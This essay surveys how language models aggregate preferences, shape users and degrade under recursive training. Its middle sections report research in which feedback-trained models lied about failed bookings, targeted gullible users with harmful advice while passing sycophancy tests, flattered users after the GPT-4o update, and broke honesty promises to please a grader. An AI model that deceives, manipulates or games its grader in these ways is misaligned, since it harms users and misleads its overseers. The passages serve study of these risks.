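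Barriers may well be the better compromise, since no rater puts them last. But if the developer never shows raters the option of doing nothing, pellets win by 55 to 45, so the choice of which answers to compare can decide the outcome. The raters don't know they are voting under a Borda count, and the developer may not know either. Because a single score hides disagreement among raters, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the scoring model predict a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range would indicate that raters disagree.

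### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers use models to help people reach an agreement of their own. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. Its name comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in rational discussion. The machine acts as a mediator for a group that disagrees about a question such as immigration or universal childcare. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe the two rounds of voting inside it. The whole process runs as follows:

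1. Each member of the group writes down an opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting method called the Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner.
5. The machine repeats this until it has four winning drafts. The members rank the four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
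6. The members criticise that statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to draft revised versions, which they rank again.

The Schulze rule compares every pair of options by majority vote, and an option that beats all the others wins. If no option does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule compares how strong the victories are. With the slug rankings, it would choose pellets, whereas preference training chooses barriers.

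*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports that the trial took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents. Participants rated the machine's statements higher than those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators'. Participants' views also converged more than they did in unmediated discussion.

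They moved mostly towards the majority, though. The revised statements did take up minority criticisms, and Chooi and colleagues note that minority opinions had a noticeable influence on the winning text on average, but in some groups they may have had little. The trial also can't show whether minority members found the majority's reasons convincing or simply gave way.

A procedure is also less fair if some people won't take part in it. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was facilitating it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If such people stay away, the group will reach agreement more easily only because they are missing.

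### Objections to computed consensus

The philosopher Volpe (2025), whose argument Zaghouani summarises, argues that a machine built to maximise agreement is based on a misreading of Habermas. In Volpe's account, Habermas treats some consensus as a precondition of good discussion but doesn't want discussion steered towards consensus. People deliberate to work out and justify their own positions, and a system that searches for a statement they will all endorse may cut that work short.

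In *Computing consensus*, the linguistic anthropologist Janet Connor (2026) looks at Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Polis doesn't allow replies. It turns the votes into a table of numbers, groups together the people who voted alike, and lists the statements that all the groups supported. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that the association gave up on Polis after one trial because it saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis presented as a consensus.

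The organisation behind Polis has also experimented with having Anthropic's model Claude write consensus statements, using data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One of Claude's statements was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents had supported much more specific statements. They voted 612 to 29 for better traffic flow, "especially on Scottsville Road", and 509 to 23 for officials to abstain from votes on projects to which those officials had connections. They also complained about internet prices and the influence of property developers. Connor argues that Claude's versions removed the conflict and mostly left out the local government, whose job it would be to act.

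This evidence comes from six statements that the experimenters never put to residents. The trouble in this case came from having Claude summarise a general summary of the comments, which had already lost some of the detail. The residents' own list also answers part of Connor's objection, because it came from the same voting system and it is specific and contains conflict.

*Public Opinion in the Age of AI (2026)* raises the larger concern that AI can blur the difference between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. If participants vote mostly on bland statements that a model wrote to be agreeable, the platform will record high agreement, and officials may read that as public support.

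Others doubt that a small group's agreement can represent anyone else's. *AI and Democratic Publics* describes the hope that randomly chosen citizens can represent the whole public, and compares such panels to "lossy representations". However fair its discussion, such a panel's statement is then also a summary of a summary, because the panel itself only summarizes the public.

In reply, Zaghouani proposes changing what the machine optimises and what people can do about the result. Each draft would have to cover the main groups of opinion and at least one minority criticism, and include a line naming the conflict that remains. Participants could trace each clause to the contributions behind it, challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and refuse to ratify the final text. Nobody has yet tested such a system. Tracing and ratification would answer the complaint about misrepresentation but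 not Volpe's complaint, because the drafts would still compete for endorsement.

### Voting rules that protect minorities

Chooi and colleagues think the Habermas Machine uses the wrong voting rule for finding common ground, because its Schulze rule lets a slim majority override everyone else. They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under this rule, a group with 30% of the voters can block an option if its members all prefer more than 70% of the options to it. For a larger group, the required share is smaller.

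In the slug example, the 45 raters who object to pellets can block that option if they all prefer more than 55% of the options to it. They all prefer two of the three, or 67%, so they can block pellets. All 100 raters prefer barriers to doing nothing, so they can block doing nothing, which leaves only barriers.

The Borda count led to the same choice, but it doesn't guarantee this protection. Suppose 60 raters put pellets first and split evenly over the other two answers, while 40 put pellets last and also split evenly. Pellets then win the Borda count with 120 points to 90 for each of the others, although the 40 could block them under the veto rule. But the veto would then reject the first choice of 60% of the raters.

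The number of possible written statements is practically unlimited, so Chooi and colleagues measure each set of statements by how likely a language model is to produce it. They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. If a slight majority likes the insult and nobody distinguishes between the neutral versions, the Schulze rule selects the insult from a sample of 100 drafts. Under the veto rule, any group larger than 1% of the voters can block the insult.

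The method looks for an acceptable statement by sampling drafts and voters, then letting each voter in turn strike out a share of the remaining drafts. In tests on opinions that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people, it reliably found statements that few coalitions would want to block, while the Schulze rule and simple plurality voting sometimes didn't. A language model asked directly for a common-ground statement also did well, but much less well when it was poorly matched to the population. Nobody has shown yet that real participants would find the results fairer.

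The guarantee also depends on the model that writes the drafts. If the model seldom writes drafts that a minority likes, that minority will rarely prefer enough of the alternatives to a bad draft to block it. Whoever chooses the model therefore has some control over how much the rule protects minorities.

A chatbot answering a gardener can handle disagreement about pellets more easily than a group that must adopt one text, because it can explain that people disagree and why. Doing this would also improve its answers on the questions that divide economists, but it would produce less of the convergence Matthews hopes for.

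### The consent of the writers

None of these methods involves asking the people who wrote the training text. Publishing it where anyone could read it might count as tacit consent. John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that someone who merely travels on a country's roads has tacitly consented to obey its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying there, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

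A gardener who posted on a forum in 2012 had no reason to expect that a company would train a chatbot on the post, and so is in a similar position to Hume's passenger. Users who rate answers today come closer to consenting, since they choose to send feedback. But a rating may allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in the data settings. People can also consent to the use of their words without agreeing with what a model produces from them. An upland gardener might gladly share a post about sowing lettuce in May and still object if neighbours get advice from the model to sow in March.

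Refusing is also difficult. A forum can block AI crawlers, as many sites now do, but the block doesn't affect models already trained on its posts.

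## The view that a model is an agent that shapes its users

Unlike the memory and agreement views, which mostly concern what people put into a model, the agent view concerns how a model affects people. For example, a gardener who keeps every post out of the training data may still follow a chatbot's advice about slugs. Supporters of the agent view make claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a model's output changes what people do. A stronger claim is that a model's predictions change what they predict, so each new model learns from a world that the last one altered. The strongest is that training on users' responses rewards a model for changing its users.

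### A social actor without intentions

When someone asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a symptom, the reply affects whether they seek care or wait. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think this is enough to make the model a social actor, in the sociological sense of anything whose behaviour influences that of others. They want social scientists to study models as they study other actors, by recording which values each model shows and how it tends to make decisions, measuring how its advice affects people, and tracing those effects into later training data.

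Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are partly concerned about accountability. A patient can question a doctor's advice and has some recourse if it was negligent. Someone who relies on a model may get a single answer with no reliable account of the reasoning and nobody to hold responsible. Requiring a person to approve the model's recommendations may not help, since a busy person may approve all of them. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also point to decades of research on automation in which people relied on machines too little as well as too much, and sometimes rejected a machine after seeing it make a mistake.

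This definition of a social actor is broad enough to include a traffic light, which also influences what people do. Calling a model a social actor therefore does little to distinguish it from other equipment.

In *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, the political scientist Öhman (2025) attributes the agency to the past itself. Öhman describes data as traces of past events, and a model as a way of combining those traces into something that can respond. Öhman thinks a model consists of the past rather than merely reflecting it, just as a dish consists of its ingredients. On this account, a program that finds a tumour in an X-ray is performing an act of memory.

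Other writers on AI and memory fear that machines, or the powerful groups behind them, will control how people see the past. Öhman worries instead that the past will gain power over the present, whatever its merits, and cites the legal system's growing dependence on machines as an example. A gardening chatbot could have the same effect if it kept basing its lettuce sowing dates on twenty years of forum posts after the local climate had warmed. But the argument leaves out living people who also shape the model, such as the developers who choose which records of the past go into the training data and the raters who decide which answers the model learns to prefer.

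### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences its own target in this way. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result once people act on that model. Retraining then follows the rule

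θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ(current)).

Each model is the best fit to a world that the previous model partly shaped. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

Suppose a garden shop's website predicts what share of visitors with slug trouble will choose barriers over pellets, and displays barriers more prominently when the prediction is higher. Without the model, 70% would choose barriers. For each point by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the display adds a quarter of a point. The first model learns from old sales and predicts 70%, which lifts the real share to 75%. The next predicts 75% and lifts the share to 76.25%. Retraining settles at just under 76.7%, where the prediction is correct partly because the model made it so. (The arithmetic is that of Perdomo and colleagues' own example,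 a coin whose bias depends on the score a model gives it.)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the parameters change slightly. The loss must curve upward around its best point by at least γ, and its slope can change no faster than β as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the shop's case, the distance shrinks to a quarter each time.

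If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so successive models alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever. Traffic forecasts could alternate in a similar way if all drivers avoided whichever road was forecast to be busy.

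A stable model isn't necessarily the one with the lowest error. If the shop's model predicted 90%, the display would lift the real share to 80%. The prediction would be ten points too high, but the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170 because a lopsided outcome is easier to predict than an even one. Ordinary retraining never produces this model because it treats the existing data as fixed. A developer who accounted for the model's own influence when minimising error would choose it, and it would lower the error by exaggerating the share and so pushing customers further.

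Repeated retraining can settle on a model with high error. When people react only weakly to a model's predictions, retraining settles close to the model with the lowest error. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it settles on the model with the highest error, once the model's effect on people is taken into account.

These results apply to language models only loosely. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if the loss lacks the required upward curve, as it does for large neural networks. They also assume that the same model always produces the same data, but people who have used chatbots for five years may react differently to the same model than newcomers do. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop between chatbots and the web will settle.

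### When changing the user improves the score

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when training leads a system to make its users more predictable. They don't regard every change a system causes in its data as harmful. A working collision alarm also changes the data, because drivers brake and avoid the crash.

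A simple example shows the incentive. Suppose a chatbot's plain answers about gardening get an average approval of 0.6 a turn. Under a different policy, the chatbot spends the first turn persuading the user that testing advice is pointless. Some users dislike this, so approval averages 0.5 on that turn, but it then rises to 0.8 a turn because users are content with any confident tip.

| Total approval after | Plain answers | Shaping policy |
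|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 turns | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 turns | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 turns | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Training that scores each answer separately favours the plain answer at the first turn. Training that adds up approval over the conversation favours shaping from the second turn on. Developers can also multiply later approval by a discount factor *d* for each turn of delay. Over a long conversation, the shaping policy then earns more total approval when 0.5 + 0.8*d*/(1 − *d*) is greater than 0.6/(1 − *d*). This is true whenever *d* is above one third, so training can favour shaping even when later approval is heavily discounted.

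Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the training method would teach the behaviour to a capable enough learner, and pursued if the learner does it. In the gardening example, the incentive to shape users is present under either way of scoring, but a short-sighted training method can hide it.

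Krueger and colleagues tested whether programs that count only their current reward would still act to gain later ones. In their game, a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point next round, so a program that counts only the current reward should always defect. Programs trained in the ordinary way did. The team then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Many populations began to cooperate, giving up points now for points later, even though each learner still counted only its current reward. Programs trained with one simple learning method, without this selection, also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Counting only the current reward therefore does not reliably stop programs from acting for later gains.

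In a simulated news site, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster and typically ended up with only one type of reader. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so they showed only that changing the training method increased it. They also tried moving learners between environments, so that one learner bears the loss from shaping and another gets the benefit. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

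### Learning which users to manipulate

Language models can learn to manipulate users from ratings, at least when other models play the users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. They had it talk to simulated users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained it towards the answers the users liked, and repeated the process with the new version.

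The simulated users wanted help with a booking, advice about a risky choice, a conversation about a personal problem, or answers to political questions. Within a few rounds, the model was behaving badly in all four settings. It told users that a failed booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also encouraged users to take drugs or steal if they had said they wanted to.

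Not every user rewards such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the personal-problem setting so that only 2% of users did. The background notes on these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in this group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, two users who differed only in character traits got opposite answers. The model still targeted the group when the notes didn't call anyone gullible. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

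The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

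Most of these results show a model learning which harmful answers users will still rate well, and only some show it learning to change users. The conversations about personal problems lasted one turn, so an answer's later effects on the user could not affect its score. The clearest case of shaping is the advice on risky choices, where conversations lasted two turns. Users began undecided, and those who took the harmful option had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would take that option. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

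The experiments involved no real users, partly for ethical reasons, but the same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Tests with conversations of up to ten turns showed no significant increase in harm, even though the gardening arithmetic gives shaping a much bigger advantage at that length. Training became unstable in these longer conversations, so the result may reflect the training method more than the incentive.

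### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Preference training encourages a model to adapt its answers to the user, which is easier than changing the user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) summarises two studies of this effect. Sharma and colleagues found that raters, and the scoring models trained on their choices, sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with the user to a correct one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically that training amplifies such a bias. Roughly, if replies that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't, training makes agreement more common.

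A small bias among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose half of a model's draft replies to a believer in coffee grounds agree with the believer, the replies differ in nothing else, and raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. The usual scoring formula then gives the agreeing reply a score about 0.2 points higher. Developers normally penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, and with a penalty weight of *λ*, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/*λ*). If *λ* is 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold and the trained model agrees about 88% of the time.

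Vishwarupe and colleagues add that a sycophantic model can look balanced from outside. It agrees with one user that coffee grounds work and with another that they don't, so both opinions appear in its overall output, but neither user encounters disagreement. This is the threat to convergence that worried Matthews. Sycophancy is also a weak kind of agency, since the user's view determines the model's answer.

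A sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on 27 April and began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version the next day.

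The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it based on those users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

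The episode, which ended within days, shows that ratings from real users can push a widely used product towards agreeing with them, but not that the model changed its users so that they would rate it more highly.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that training had focused too much on short-term feedback and that it planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That could help if flattery pleases people at first and disappoints them later. But in the gardening example, long-term scoring favors the shaping policy. Whether the change helps depends on whether misled users eventually notice.

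### Models that follow the grader

Much of the reinforcement learning in recent models uses automated graders instead of users' ratings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), published by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, presents a way to measure whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a reward-seeking model looks the same as one that does what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

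In one experiment, two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other set the two are reversed. The documents describe these preferences but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

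The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

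Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

This is evidence against Shalizi's argument that calling a model an agent only changes the prompt. Both copies were given equally many documents about each party, and more reinforcement learning increased the influence of the grader's supposed wishes. But the study is about pleasing graders, mostly in programming, and doesn't show a model trying to change anyone. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may vary with context. If this tendency extended to a chatbot trained on ratings, the graders would be its users, who are much easier to influence than a program that runs tests.

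### What recommender feeds have done

Social media feeds have learned from users' responses for much longer than chatbots have. Critics accuse these feeds of creating echo chambers, in which people mostly see opinions like their own and come to hold them more firmly. The evidence is mixed, and Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, traced much of the disagreement to differences in method. Studies of who connects with whom online often find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything people read or watch tend not to.

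Audits of particular feeds disagree too. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an audit in which YouTube changed its recommendations after users with strong political views had watched about 30 moderate videos, which helped them out of their bubble. But the survey also reports one-sided results for searches on polarised topics. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. Making recommendations more partisan had no detectable polarising effect, but the experiments tested only short exposure.

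Experiments that turn a feed's algorithm off may miss effects that have already happened. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement and moved political opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to share Republican policy priorities, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

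Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after it was turned off. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. A study that asked regular chatbot users to stop using chatbots for a few weeks could miss lasting changes in the same way.

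The evidence for an effect on X comes from the minority who had chosen the chronological feed, about 1,200 people in the sample, and switching feeds in either direction did not change how hostile people felt towards the other party. The evidence also does not show that the algorithm shifted opinions for the reason that people with changed opinions use X more. A feed that promotes whatever holds attention could shift opinions without that incentive if the posts that hold attention lean one way. An owner could also deliberately choose which way the feed shifts opinions.

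### Markets also shape people

Supporters of the memory view can accept most of this evidence and still deny that a model is an agent. Markets also change what people do. A forecast about a share can move its price, and over a lifetime people may come to want what shops advertise. Farrell's point that markets need no mind behind them also applies to models.

The comparison with a market answers the social-actor argument well, because a market fits the sociological definition as easily as a model does. It also covers performative prediction, in which retraining changes people's choices without rewarding the change. Krueger and colleagues' experiments partly support the comparison. Population-based training produced far-sighted behaviour by copying high scorers, without any individual learner having to plan ahead. Competition similarly favours firms that have profitably changed their customers'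 habits.

The market comparison fits less well when a model targets susceptible users. A posted price is the same for every buyer, but Williams and colleagues' model gave sound advice to one person and encouraged another to use drugs. A salesperson in a market may also treat buyers differently, but most people would call the salesperson an agent.

The booking experiment also suggests a practical reason to care about the difference. Elevator owners in nineteenth-century Chicago looked for ways around the grain grades because they profited from it, whereas in the booking experiment, further training on ratings produced the workarounds. A developer who blocks one form of manipulation but keeps training on the same ratings therefore has to check what the next version has learned to do instead.

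## Whether training on machine-written text spoils later models

If models are a shared memory, they should get worse as copies crowd out new contributions. Researchers can test part of this prediction without studying users by training a model, training a second one on text from the first, and continuing for several generations. They look for model collapse, in which models trained this way lose accuracy and variety.

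### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one gardening post in a thousand recommends copper tape against slugs, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. A developer then trains the next model on 1,000 new posts generated by the first. The chance that none of them recommends copper tape is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, the next model has no example of the tip to learn from, and neither does any later model trained only on its predecessor's output.

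In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated that the time an item lasts under recursive training is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, an item that occurred once has about a 16% chance of lasting ten generations, while one that occurred 50 times is almost certain to last that long.

The simplest case with numbers is a bell curve. Suppose a model describes when gardeners sow lettuce by a centre and a variance, the average squared distance from the centre. A developer fits the curve to 100 sowing dates by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those dates most probable. The fitted centre is the average of the 100 dates. Because the dates lie closer to their own average than to the true centre, the fitted variance comes out too small, by 1% on average. If the developer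 draws 100 new dates from the curve, fits another curve and repeats, then after *k* generations

expected variance = (1 − 1/100)^*k* × original variance.

After 100 generations, the average variance across runs is about 37% of the original. A typical run ends near 13%, but a few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise the average. The very early and very late sowing dates disappear first.

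Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in each run still shrinks to zero. The number of generations this takes is roughly proportional to the number of points in each sample, so large datasets delay it for a long time.

Models can also fit the data poorly, which adds to the losses from sampling. If lowland gardeners sow in March and upland gardeners in May, a single bell curve fitted to their sowing dates will centre near April, when few people sow. The next model then learns from a dataset full of April dates. A more flexible model would avoid this mistake, but it could fit chance patterns in one sample too closely and pass those on.

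### The experiment that raised the alarm

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea that training on machine-written text spoils later models widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

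In their language experiment, they trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts real text. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34, and later models trained without any original text were 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

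When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly, so the main result depends on discarding all the human text. They also generated the continuations with beam search, which searches for highly probable sequences instead of sampling at random. This leaves out unusual wording in every generation, so the experiment probably overstates how fast models would degrade with ordinary sampling.

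### Keeping the old data

Developers keep their old data after training a model, and new machine text joins the older human text on the web. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it by training small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When the stories written by each generation of models replaced the previous ones, the error on test stories rose every time. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Models still got worse, though more slowly, on equally large datasets of machine-written stories without the originals, so the amount of data alone didn't explain the difference.

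They also proved a result for a simple linear model that predicts a number from *d* inputs. Each generation adds *T* examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance *σ*². If new data replace old data, the expected error after *n* generations is

*σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*.

If the data accumulate, it is

*σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × π²/6. The noise from generation *i* makes up only a fraction 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so it adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. By the hundredth generation, replacing the data gives 100 times the first model's error and accumulating them gives 1.63 times.

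This guarantee is modest, however. The hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first, but its error is still 63% higher. If all the extra data had come from the original source, its error would have fallen to less than a hundredth of the first model's. In the experiments, the "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had less variety to lose than text on the web. In a parallel test on photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved broad differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

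Other work suggests that the result holds beyond this simple case, but not in every case. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models fitted by maximum likelihood to accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) considered developers who accumulate data but can train on only a fixed amount of it each time, and found that the models got worse slowly.

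### How much a small share of machine text matters

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and machine-made data, and asked whether adding more of the same mixture keeps improving the model. In their simplest case, with many more examples than inputs,

test error ≈ *σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

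Here *n* is the number of examples, *p* is the share of them that are machine-made, and *c*² measures how far the machine-made labels depart from the truth. More data reduce only the first term, so the error stops falling at *p*²*c*² unless the developer reduces the machine-made share towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, and say that one machine-made example in a thousand can cause it.

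The larger the machine-made share, the fewer examples it takes for the floor to matter. If *σ*² and *c*² are both 1, a share of 10% sets a floor of 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 100 examples per input. A share of 0.1% sets a floor of one millionth, which the first term reaches only at a million examples per input.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sets of simple stories, of which between 0.1% and 100% were machine-written. Even moderate shares of machine-written stories slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected a plateau at larger scales but had not yet seen one. Among models trained only on machine-written stories, larger ones did better than smaller ones with less than about 10 billion tokens of training data and worse with more than about 30 billion.

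This result is consistent with the bound for accumulating data, because an error can stay bounded and still stop improving. The theory defines synthetic data as any data that differ systematically from the real data used for testing, so text by confident but mistaken human gardeners could produce the same floor on error. The theory also holds *c*² fixed, although a developer can lower it with better filters or a better generating model.

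### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers for *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions of collapse. In one case, researchers trained an image generator on its own output, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because their definition included any rise in error. Gerstgrasser's team thought the same graph showed no collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

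Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, and both papers reject the assumption that each generation's data are discarded. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would be slow. In the copper-tape type of model, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of text in existence, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

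That calculation is reassuring only about the final stage, because the copper-tape tip can disappear in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they agree that future models will lose some rare data, although nobody knows how much or how quickly.

*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that languages with little text online are most at risk from machine-written training data, because machine text can easily exceed what their speakers have written. Filters may make this worse if they misclassify unusual but authentic language as machine output and remove it.

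### The machine-written share of new text

Pew estimates that about a third of recently published English text is machine-written, and Graphite estimates about half, but they used different samples. Pew ran the Open Pangram detector on about 490,000 Common Crawl pages from January 2021 to July 2026, including 10,000 from the final month, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that these dated pages are not a random subset of the web. Because Pew's figure pools more than three years of pages, the machine-written share of the newest pages is probably higher.

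Jonas Dolezal and colleagues instead used data from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). They also found evidence that more AI text brings less variety of meaning and a more positive tone.

Graphite's higher figure covers a narrower range of pages. According to Axios, the firm sampled 55,400 URLs from Common Crawl, limited to articles and lists of at least 100 words. By its count, the machine-written share had reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two.

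None of these figures is the *p* in Dohmatob's formula, because developers filter what they crawl and also train on decades of older text. The share of AI text also varies by source. In 2026 the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of .com pages of any age, but on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also train on machine text on purpose, which suggests that it doesn't always spoil the result. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nvidia's framework for producing such data. The company has also published collections of invented personas whose characteristics match real-world distributions. Developers can partly prevent the loss of rare cases by setting the distribution in advance, for example by requesting upland gardeners in their real-world proportion, but this only works for cases they have thought of.

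Developers can also check some machine output. They can keep only the programs that pass their tests, or the proofs that a proof checker accepts, and so train later models on correct solutions that no person had written. No program can check a slug remedy, because somebody has to try it in a garden.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the remaining risks. In some experiments, repeated training on purely synthetic data brought diminishing gains and eventually did harm. Models also became more fragile when their synthetic data came from only a few sources. The usual remedy is to keep real human data in the mixture.

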